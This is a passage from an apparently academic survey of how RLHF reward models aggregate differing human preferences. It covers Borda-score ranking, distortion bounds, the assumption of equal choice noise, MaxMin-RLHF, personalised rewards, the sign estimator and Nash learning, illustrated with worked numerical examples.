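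*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as differences between annotators or in the instructions they receive. In one public dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. The combined model's scores imply a trade-off between helpfulness and harm, although nobody had decided what that trade-off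 should be.

### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues were the first to show that, in RLHF, a single reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar rule for elections in the eighteenth century.

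Halpern and colleagues' version of the proof considers a single prompt and assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between answers y and z that y wins, r(y) the score of y, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

1. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the match with the data.
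2. Raising r(y) improves the match if y wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if y wins less often. At the best fit, y's actual and predicted win rates must therefore be equal:

   average of P(y, z) over z = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z.

3. The left side is y's Borda score. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises.
4. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

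The proof holds regardless of where the win rates come from. The Borda scores recover the shared ranking if everybody has the same one and makes random errors, but if people have different rankings, the same calculation acts as a voting rule.

In the earlier example of three types of reader, the short and long summaries each had a total utility of 4, and the medium one had 3. If the readers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, while short and long tie. This rule therefore gives the medium summary the highest reward, even though it has the lowest total utility. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more favourably, as a preference for answers that no group strongly objects to.

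The maximin rule would also pick the medium summary, since every reader gets 1 from it and somebody gets 0 from each of the others. But the fitted utilities don't measure how well off readers are relative to one another. If we added ten to all the utilities of readers who prefer long summaries and those who slightly prefer medium ones, the maximin rule would pick the short summary, even though none of the comparisons would change.

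Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the developer shows. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the annotators have one set of utilities (Ada's) and half have another (Ben's).

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben's type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose answers 1 and 2 appear equally often. Answer 2 gets the highest reward if answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers shown, but answer 1 does if answer 3 makes up 4%. Answers 1 and 2 are almost evenly matched, but answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52%. Showing answer 3 more often therefore raises answer 1's reward relative to answer 2's, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

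To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top-ranked option for 136 of them. Language models make this worse because they often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions affects what the other answers are compared with.

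### What comparisons leave out

A Borda score reflects how often an answer wins, but total utility also depends on how much people gain or lose. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer Y by 4. If they all choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, X wins

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores X above Y. But the average utility of X, minus that of Y, is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the utilitarian rule picks Y.

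The developer can't fix this by collecting more comparisons of the same kind, because a very different population would produce the same data.

| Population | Share of comparisons X wins | Average utility of X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer X by 2, 40% prefer Y by 4 | 53.6% | −0.40 |
| Everyone prefers X by 0.143 | 53.6% | +0.14 |
| 60% prefer X by 2, 40% prefer Y by 40 | 52.8% | −14.80 |

If each annotator gives only one anonymous choice, the first two populations produce indistinguishable data. Y has the larger total in the first and X in the second, so no method that uses only these data can pick the right answer for both. In the third row, the minority's stake is ten times what it was in the first, but X's share of wins falls by less than one percentage point. Annotators who prefer Y by 4 already choose it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that rate.

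The problem comes from the curve that turns utilities into choices. If the chance of choosing X instead followed a straight line, ½ + d/10, where d is how much the annotator prefers X, the first group would choose X 70% of the time and the second 10%. X would then win 46% of comparisons, and Y would correctly come out ahead. Halpern and colleagues point out that total utility is unidentifiable for any curve that isn't a straight line. A straight line can also hold only over a limited range of d, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

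*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates the danger with an imaginary assistant that helps students apply to college. Most customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grants less. This saves most users a minor distraction, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

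The limit on each annotator's influence also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Friedman's hundred "pleasure machines" could not get nearly everything under a reward model, because each would have only as many votes as anyone else. But the limit restricts the influence of a student who needs a grant just as much as that of a fanatic.

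*The Sign Estimator* describes this limit in terms of weights. If annotators' utilities are linear in the answers' features, and the differences between the answers shown are normally distributed, the fit recovers a weighted average of the annotators' utilities. An annotator's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator chooses the first of two answers. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided annotator, 0.10 for one who chooses one answer 88% of the time, and 0.02 at 98%. As an annotator's preferences grow stronger, the weight falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so the annotator's influence on the scores levels off instead of disappearing. *The Sign Estimator* overstates this when it concludes that, in the limit, the fit ignores the annotators with the strongest preferences.

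Later steps can magnify a small lead. In the first population, X scores 0.143 more than Y. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 0.1, the best system's ratio of X to Y is e^(0.143/0.1), or about 4.2, times the original model's. A 54–46 split among annotators can therefore greatly change what every user sees. Some developers also collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which discards the evidence that the vote was close.

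### Choice noise as the unit of utility

If the developer does record who made each choice, and asks every annotator about the same pair many times, the first two populations in the table are easy to tell apart, because annotators in the first choose consistently and those in the second choose almost at random. The developer still can't simply measure each person's utilities and add them up, because a measurement such as "prefers X by 2" needs a unit, and the Bradley–Terry formula takes that unit from the randomness of people's choices.

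Recall that the parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. The chance of choosing X is

σ(β × (u(X) − u(Y))),

so choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility. Suppose Ada and Ben would each gain 2 units from getting the answer they prefer, but Ada's β is ½ and Ben's is 1. Ben chooses his preferred answer 88% of the time and Ada chooses hers 73% of the time. A developer who assumes that β is 1 for both will conclude that Ben gains 2 and Ada gains 1.

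If both pupils, Ada and Ben, had the utility function √x but Ada compared shares of a good twice as noisily as Ben, the developer would infer ½√x for her and √x for him. Ada would then look like Sen's person A, who gets half as much utility as the pleasure-wizard. The utilitarian rule would give her 20 units out of 100, although she and Ben would benefit equally from equal shares.

If people choose without error, no amount of choice data can distinguish ½√x from √x, because both functions rank every share and every gamble in the same way. Errors seem to make it possible to compare utility between people, but only because the developer has assumed that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

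Ada might choose less reliably because she is tired, is reading in her second language or has a disability that makes the screen hard to use. None of these would mean that the answer matters less to her. Asking her the same question a thousand times would measure the 73% precisely, but wouldn't show whether it reflects noise or her utilities. Separating the two requires an assumption that fixes one of them. Methods that let β vary between annotators can attribute the difference to noise only because they assume that everyone has the same underlying utilities.

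A single reward model never calculates Ada's utility, but the noise in her choices still reduces her influence. Suppose she prefers the short answer by 2 and Ben prefers the long one by 2, with the same β values as before. Ada picks the short answer 73% of the time and Ben picks it 12% of the time, so it wins 42.5% of their comparisons. The reward model therefore scores the long answer about 0.30 higher, only because Ben is more consistent. An annotator who always picked the longer answer to save effort would be even more consistent, and would look like someone with very strong preferences.

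In 1881 Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can perceive as a common unit: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1, a person chooses the better answer 75% of the time when its reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.10 points. A developer who assumes equal noise therefore follows Edgeworth's proposal, treating each just-noticeable difference as about 1.10 points of reward for everyone.

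Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend the proposal formally in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. They suppose that each person i prefers one bundle of goods to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold δᵢ, and that society has a threshold too. Under their main axiom, if a change affects only one person, society must prefer it exactly when that person does, so society can't be more or less sensitive to the change than that person is.

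Raising Ada's utility by one of her thresholds must therefore raise society's utility by one of society's thresholds. The same is true of Ben, so one step for Ada counts as much as one step for Ben. Comparing allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart for everyone, society must maximise

u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ.

This sum compares people's gains, as the utilitarian rule requires, but it can't show who is better off.

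The axiom fits some common moral judgements. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), Argenziano and Gilboa imagine two colleagues who both want the only parking space beside their building. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Bob would not notice having to climb two steps, but Jim would, so counting noticeable differences gives Jim the space. Here the disabled person gets more, unlike in Sen's example.

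The draft also describes a case in which the method seems unfair. Someone has to share out an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a person who knows little about wine. The method gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who notices many more differences between the two. But the connoisseur probably developed that taste by drinking good wine in the past. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a model with several time periods could account for what the other person might learn to enjoy.

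Annotation is more like the wine example than the parking example, where Jim's threshold reflects how hard the steps are for him. An annotator's threshold reflects how well that person can tell two texts apart, which may have little to do with who benefits from the better text. A doctor could distinguish two explanations of a treatment more reliably than a frightened patient could, even though the patient has far more at stake. Argenziano and Gilboa say that a meaningful comparison between people doesn't oblige society to act on it. Treating everyone's choices as equally noisy is therefore a possible ethical rule for weighing people, but developers who adopt it by default haven't argued for it.

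### How much total utility RLHF can lose

Even if everyone's noise is equal, comparisons can fail to identify the best answer. Distortion measures how bad the chosen answer can be. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best possible total utility, and a distortion of 3 means it might achieve only a third of it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of RLHF. They assume that every user's utility for every answer is between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. Multiplying the utilities by β puts them in units of the noise in people's choices, so nobody can prefer one answer to another by more than β units.

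They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers, even with data from unlimited users. For RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion is at most the square of this number. For large β, it is also at least about β, which is twice the limit for the best rule.

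| β | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by 1 | Distortion of any rule is at least | Distortion of RLHF without the penalty is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators choose more reliably. A reliable annotator picks the better answer almost every time, whether it is moderately or much better, so their choices reveal less about how much better it is.

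A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction shows why even the best rule can fail. Suppose β is 5 and 2.47% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining users get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The few users with strong preferences exactly offset the many with weak ones, so every comparison between two answers splits evenly. No rule can identify the special answer from such data, even though its average utility is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of every other answer.

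This ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer would reduce the ratio to about 1.015 without changing anyone's choices. The bounds therefore rely on zero being meaningful, as well as on utilities lying between 0 and 1.

Developers normally include the penalty, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. The original model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps the trained system from producing it much more often, so the choice is effectively between A and B. A's average utility is about 0.1 and B's is 0.0002, so A is about 500 times better.

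Suppose C appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. A wins 0.022% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 0.025% because a few people like it very much. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and training moves the system towards B, which is the far worse answer.

This example depends on annotators spending nearly all their time on an answer the original model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) showed that such a mismatch causes the exponential growth. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. In a representative range of penalty strengths, this version's distortion is proportional to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an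 answer appears in the comparisons and how often the original model produces it. Because B is a logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch adds only about 7 to it. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner", which is fair if "decent" means that no other method using the same data could guarantee much more. According to a lay summary of the paper, RLHF without a mismatch can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The bound in the abstract doesn't guarantee that, because when β is 5, even the best rule can end up with only 39% of the best achievable total utility.

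Developers can act on this result by asking annotators to compare answers from the model they are about to train, and by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers gives less protection. But neither approach would help Ada if her answers were noisier than Ben's, because the theorems assume that everyone has the same β.

### When one reward model does little harm

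One reward model can rank answers correctly even if people have different utility functions. Suppose everyone prefers answer y to answer z, some much more strongly than others. Then y has the higher average utility. Each person is also more likely to choose y than z against any third answer, so y has the higher Borda score too. If everyone ranks all the answers the same way, the fitted model recovers that ranking even when people differ in how noisily they choose and how strong their preferences are. Annotators may rank answers in roughly the same way when they judge whether a program works or an answer gets a date right. Halpern and colleagues note that single-reward methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

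Even then, a reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. The Borda proof lets each answer have any score, but a real reward model calculates every score from the same parameters. Fitting the annotators' other comparisons well can require parameters that get the comparison they all agree on wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that this can happen when a model's scores are linear in a fixed list of features.

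Disagreement also does less damage when preferences are weak compared with the noise, because the logistic curve is almost straight near its middle. Suppose Ada prefers the short answer by 0.2 and Ben prefers the long one by 0.4. The short answer wins 47.6% of their comparisons, so the long answer correctly scores higher. In Gölz and colleagues' model with β at 1, RLHF without the penalty always achieves at least 85% of the best total. But weak preferences take many comparisons to detect.

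*The Sign Estimator* proves that even when people disagree strongly, the majority's choice between two answers is the one with the higher average utility, provided that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For example, if half the annotators prefer X by 3 and half prefer Y by 1, X is better by 1 on average and wins 61% of the comparisons. The result doesn't cover the earlier population, in which a minority had the stronger preference, or the Pell Grants case, because neither is symmetric.

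With more than two answers, symmetry isn't enough to make standard RLHF reliable, because Borda scores combine many different comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a stricter condition is enough, given some technical requirements: people's departures from the average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. This condition could hold for random differences in taste, but not for a topic that matters greatly to one group and hardly at all to everyone else.

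In simulations, the losses are much smaller than in the worst cases. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a reward model on their anonymous choices. The model agreed with the average of their utilities on 89.6% of test pairs. In *The Sign Estimator*, which simulated people modelled on real ones, standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs. The researchers could measure these errors because they had specified everyone's utilities, including the common unit, before simulating any choices.

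## Training methods that model different people separately

Several newer methods keep people's preferences separate for longer than a single reward model does. Most still produce one system for everybody, so they must eventually combine the preferences, which requires some comparison between people.

### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a reward model for each of several groups and then apply the maximin rule to the groups. Nobody has to say who belongs to which group, but the developer must know which choices came from the same annotator and decide how many groups to look for. The method has five steps:

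1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose model best predicts that annotator's choices.
3. Refit each model to its members' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that each group's model gives the current system's answers, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Train the system a little to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Then return to step 4.

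In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured concise ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. But a review can be both, so this test doesn't show what happens when two groups' preferences conflict.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge. The table shows how often each trained system beat the original model, according to the standards of each of two groups.

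| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten A annotators per B annotator | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When group A had ten times as many annotators as group B, the single reward model predicted only 42% of group B's choices, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method improves the minority's win rate by over 33%, from 45.1 to 60.0. But they describe fitting the group models to equal numbers of annotators, so the fairer comparison is with 52.0, which makes the improvement 15%. In two other pairs of groups, the same comparison gives gains of only two or three percentage points. There were also only 50 test prompts, so if each counted once, a win rate would have a standard error of about seven points.

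### Maximin and arbitrary zeros

In Sen's example, where Ada's utility is ½√a and Ben's is √b, maximin gives Ada 80 of the 100 units, which makes the two equally well off and seems to be what she needs. But reward models have no natural zero, so we can add any constant to all of Ada's fitted scores without changing how well they predict her choices, even though that constant can change the allocation maximin picks.

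| Ada's fitted score | Ben's fitted score | Maximin split (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| ½√a − 5 | √b | 100/0 |
| ½√a | √b | 80/20 |
| ½√a + 5 | √b | 36/64 |
| ½√a + 10 | √b | 0/100 |

In the top row, Ada's score never rises above zero and Ben's never falls below it, so Ada counts as worse off at every split. In the bottom row, her score is at least 10 and his is at most 10, so the rule gives him everything. Training sets a zero for each group's model, but that zero can depend on details such as the model's starting parameters, so which group counts as "worst-off" may be an artefact of the fitting.

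Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum of the fitted rewards without fixing a common zero. This isn't a problem in their illustration, where a robot delivers goods to two groups, because a group that the robot never visits gets a reward of exactly zero. Answers to a prompt have no such natural zero.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Under mild technical conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining different types' rewards that always gives the same ranking of answers, whichever of the equally well-fitting rewards we use. For example, adding 5 to Ada's scores adds the same amount to every answer's weighted sum, so the ranking stays the same. The result rules out both maximin and Nash welfare.

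A developer could set the zero point of each group's reward scale by measuring reward relative to the original model's answers. Maximin would then help whichever group had gained least from training. That may be a reasonable aim, but it ignores how well the original model already served each group, and it still compares gains in units that may differ between groups.

### Personal reward models and a welfare function

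Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, go further and fit a reward model for every annotator. One person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a whole model, so the personal models share most of their parts:

1. Represent each answer by a list of features, using a network that everyone's data helps to train.
2. Give each annotator a personal list of weights on those features, fitted to that annotator's choices. The weighted sum of an answer's features is its reward for that person.
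3. Either train a separate system for each person or cluster of people, or combine the rewards and train one system.

A new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to fit their own weights. To combine the rewards r₁ to rₙ, Park and colleagues use

(1/α) × log((e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αrₙ)) / n).

The number α sets how much the rule favours people with low rewards. The formula becomes the average as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. Large positive values favour whoever has the highest reward. The table applies the formula to the two tutoring timetables from the start. One gives Ada a utility of 9 and Ben 2, and the other gives Ada 5 and Ben 4.

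| α | Ada 9, Ben 2 | Ada 5, Ben 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| −0.1 | 4.90 | 4.49 |
| −0.2 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| Minus infinity | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The choice switches to the more equal timetable at an α between −0.1 and −0.2. At α = −0.2, adding ten to both of Ben's numbers switches it back, with combined scores of 10.28 and 7.70. Under the formula, adding the same constant to everyone's rewards never changes the choice, but adding a constant to one person's rewards can change it for any α except 0. Park and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between the same two limits, which caps how far apart people's zeros can be but doesn't establish where they are.

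Park and colleagues also propose asking annotators for probabilities instead of choices, so that someone might give one answer 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each person's probabilities must add up to 1, and only this normalisation fixes a zero for each of them. An annotator who finds both answers excellent will therefore report 0.5 for each, and so will one who finds both useless. Park and colleagues show that combining these probabilities gives the same result as combining rewards, but they assume that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound.

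Rules that favour the lowest number are also easy to manipulate. In an example from the same paper, one annotator truly assigns two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everybody else assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to 0.33 and 0.67. If the first annotator instead reports 0.87 and 0.13, the result becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which matches that annotator's true probabilities, however many others there are. Park and colleagues suggest charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

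The main experiment used 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. With the larger of two language models, personal and clustered reward models predicted the annotators' other choices significantly better than a single model did, as long as training could also adjust the shared features. This is good evidence that the five had lasting differences in taste. A separate experiment used the welfare function to combine scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence, so neither experiment tested it on different people's rewards.

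*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses one reward function with two inputs, the situation being judged and a hidden variable z that describes the annotator. A second network infers z from several of the annotator's choices. The reward function has the same form as Harsanyi's extended utility function, and Broome's objection applies to it. We could add any function of z to the reward without changing anybody's predicted choices, so the model may predict each person's choices perfectly and still be useless for working out who is better off.

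### Hidden types and regret

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) avoids the problem of zeros by minimising the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it would get from a system trained only for that type, minus the reward it gets from the shared system. Adding 5 to all of Ada's rewards raises both terms by 5, so her regret stays the same.

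Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained system is than the original model to give an answer. The steps are:

1. Make one copy of the original system for each type, and start by assuming the types are equally common.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well that type's copy predicts the annotator's choices.
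3. Retrain each copy on everyone's choices, weighting annotators by their probability of being that type. Update the estimate of how common each type is, and repeat from step 2.
4. Train a shared system on the same data and calculate each type's regret.
5. Give more weight to the types with the most regret, retrain the shared system, and repeat.

Suppose there are two types and an annotator makes three choices. If the first type's copy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second type's copy gives each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³), or about 0.89. MaxMin-RLHF would assign the annotator to the first type and ignore the roughly 0.11 probability that they belong to the second.

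In Sen's example, Ada's best outcome is all 100 units, which gives her a utility of 5, so her regret is 5 − ½√a. Ben's is 10 − √b. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when Ada gets 36 units and Ben gets 64, which leaves each with a regret of 2. Ada gets more than the 20 units she gets under the utilitarian rule, but still less than half, even though she is the worse-off person, because she has less utility to lose. Minimax regret avoids comparing people's utility levels by ignoring them, which is what Sen objected to in the utilitarian rule.

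The rule still compares the sizes of people's losses. Doubling Ada's numbers wouldn't change how she ranks the splits, but it would make the rule divide the units equally. Chidambaram and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula and its extension to larger sets of answers, with the same noise for everyone, so the unit of utility again comes from how consistently people choose.

### The sign estimator

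The method in *The Sign Estimator* needs neither groups nor annotator identities. It keeps the single reward model and changes only how developers measure its fit. Standard training penalises a model according to how improbable it made each recorded choice, so the sizes of the score differences matter. The sign estimator works like this:

1. Collect anonymous comparisons as usual.
2. For any candidate set of scores, count how often the answer the annotator chose is the one with the higher score.
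3. Choose the scores with the highest count.

The best scores therefore agree with as many people's choices as possible. As the previous section explained, if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Ranking the answers by average utility then agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can agree with more choices.

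In the simulation described earlier, where people's utilities didn't have to be symmetric, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from 12% of pairs to 8%. If we treat the scores' dependence on the answers' features as a direction in space, the angle between the estimated and correct directions fell from 63° to 41°. This is a useful improvement for such a small change in method, though 41° is a large error. Halving the theoretical error bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

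The sign estimator can't help when a minority has much more at stake. *The Sign Estimator* criticises standard RLHF with an example in which 70% of users prefer one option by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the alternative by 3 or more. Standard RLHF picks the majority's option, which has the lower average utility. The sign estimator would pick it too, because that option wins at least 51% of comparisons.

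The paper assumes that some reference option is worth 0 to everyone, but this doesn't affect the ranking because ranking options by average utility doesn't depend on where each person's zero is. The assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy matters more. Two equally common types are always symmetric around their average, so the sign estimator would give the same result as the utilitarian rule in Sen's example. If Ada and Ben chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the 20/80 split would be chosen over the even split in 54% of comparisons.

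The next table compares Ada's share under each objective, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original model. If she chooses between shares without error, all three functions fit her choices.

| Objective | Ada has ½√a | Ada has ½√a + 5 | Ada has √a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 36 | 36 | 50 |
| Park and colleagues' formula, α = −1 | 71 | 33 | 50 |
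| Maximin | 80 | 36 | 50 |

Every objective depends on the unit of each person's utility scale, and the bottom two also depend on its zero. A fitted model would also give Ada ½√a if she had Ben's utility function but chose twice as noisily. Maximin could then give her 80 units, although an even split would be best under any of these objectives if they used her true utility function.

### What richer feedback reveals

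Every method that models people separately needs data that shows how they differ. With only one anonymous comparison per annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences.

Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes indifferent annotators from those with strong preferences. Indifferent annotators make the same choice both times in 50% of cases, while annotators who prefer one answer by 3 do so in 91%. Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate how much preferences vary and correct DPO for the variation. Instead of repeating questions, they can train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person and use it to predict how someone would answer the same question twice.

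Their correction is an approximation that works best when preferences are weak. If half the annotators prefer X by 0.5 and half prefer Y by 0.5, the true variance is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.24. With preferences of 3, the true variance is 9 and the formula gives only 3.3.

If somebody of every type judges each pair, an exact method is available. Suppose there are three equally common types, two of which prefer X by 2 while the other prefers Y by 5. X wins 59% of ordinary comparisons, although Y has the larger total utility. Now keep only the cases in which all three types make the same choice. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that they agree on X rather than Y are

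e² × e² × e^(−5) = e^(−1), or about 0.37.

The exponents add up to the total difference in utility, so Y correctly ranks higher. But the three types agree in only about 2% of cases, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method like this one that reliably finds the best system must discard every disagreement. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage.

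In their simulation with three types of annotator, they kept asking about each pair until all three types agreed. Reward models trained on these agreed choices matched the average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training.

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal that their preferences differ, even if each person chooses only once. Suppose half the annotators assign short, medium and long answers utilities of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half assign the reverse. In a comparison of any two answers, each is chosen half the time, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators choose among all three, only 5% pick the medium answer, compared with 33% of indifferent annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences, provided that utilities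 are linear in known features, the answers vary enough, and the number of users is unlimited. They also report that training on three-way choices worked better than training on pairs.

Response times can also help, provided that everyone is equally cautious. Developers could let annotators say that two answers are equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, responses that a forced choice between two answers conceals, or both.

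In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a method for developers who have only anonymous pairwise comparisons. They accept that infinitely many mixtures of preferences would fit such data. They look instead for a small set of reward functions in which the proportion ranking X above Y matches the proportion of annotators who prefer X, and train a system on each function. Users could then pick a system, or the developer could draw one at random for each request. A random draw keeps the majority's view from determining every response, but a viewpoint's influence still depends on how many people hold it, regardless of how much they have at stake.

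Even with this extra information, preferences are still measured in units of choice noise, so comparing people's preferences requires the earlier assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

### Learning from majorities without a score

The survey by Halpern and colleagues also covers Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give answers scores at all. It treats training as a game between two systems:

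1. Fit a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the share of annotators who prefer one to the other.
2. Have both systems answer the same prompt.
3. Train each system to produce answers that the preference model expects to beat the other's.
4. Stop when neither can improve.

The result is a system whose answers have at least an even chance of being preferred to those of any other system. Such a system exists even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers short, medium, long, a third rank them medium, long, short, and a third rank them long, short, medium. Two thirds prefer short to medium, two thirds prefer medium to long, and two thirds prefer long to short. If a system always gives the same answer, two thirds of annotators prefer a different one, but a system that gives each answer a third of the time has an even chance of being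 preferred to any other.

Nash learning also avoids a weakness of Borda scores. In Shirali and colleagues' example with three answers, the reward model's top-ranked answer changed from answer 2 to answer 1 when answer 3 appeared more often. Answer 2 narrowly beats each of the others, so Nash learning picks it however often answer 3 appears.

In exchange, the developer gives up any measure of how good an answer is or how much anyone loses from it. In the earlier population where 60% preferred X by 2 and 40% preferred Y by 4, X won 53.6% of comparisons, so Nash learning would always give X. It would do the same if the minority preferred Y by 40. Halpern and colleagues report that the method achieves the best possible welfare guarantee, but the earlier results on distortion showed that even the best guarantee from such comparisons can be weak.

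When Ada and Ben divide 100 units and choose without error, each split in any pair gets one vote, so Nash learning does not favor an even split over giving everything to one of them. If their choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula with Sen's utilities, the 20/80 split beats every other split, and Ada gets 20 units, as she does under the utilitarian rule.

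## Comparing people by resources, capabilities or agreed norms

All these training methods start from what people prefer. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% never defined values. They found the papers by following citations from four well-known papers that helped establish training on human feedback, so the figures may exaggerate how common these practices are in the whole field.

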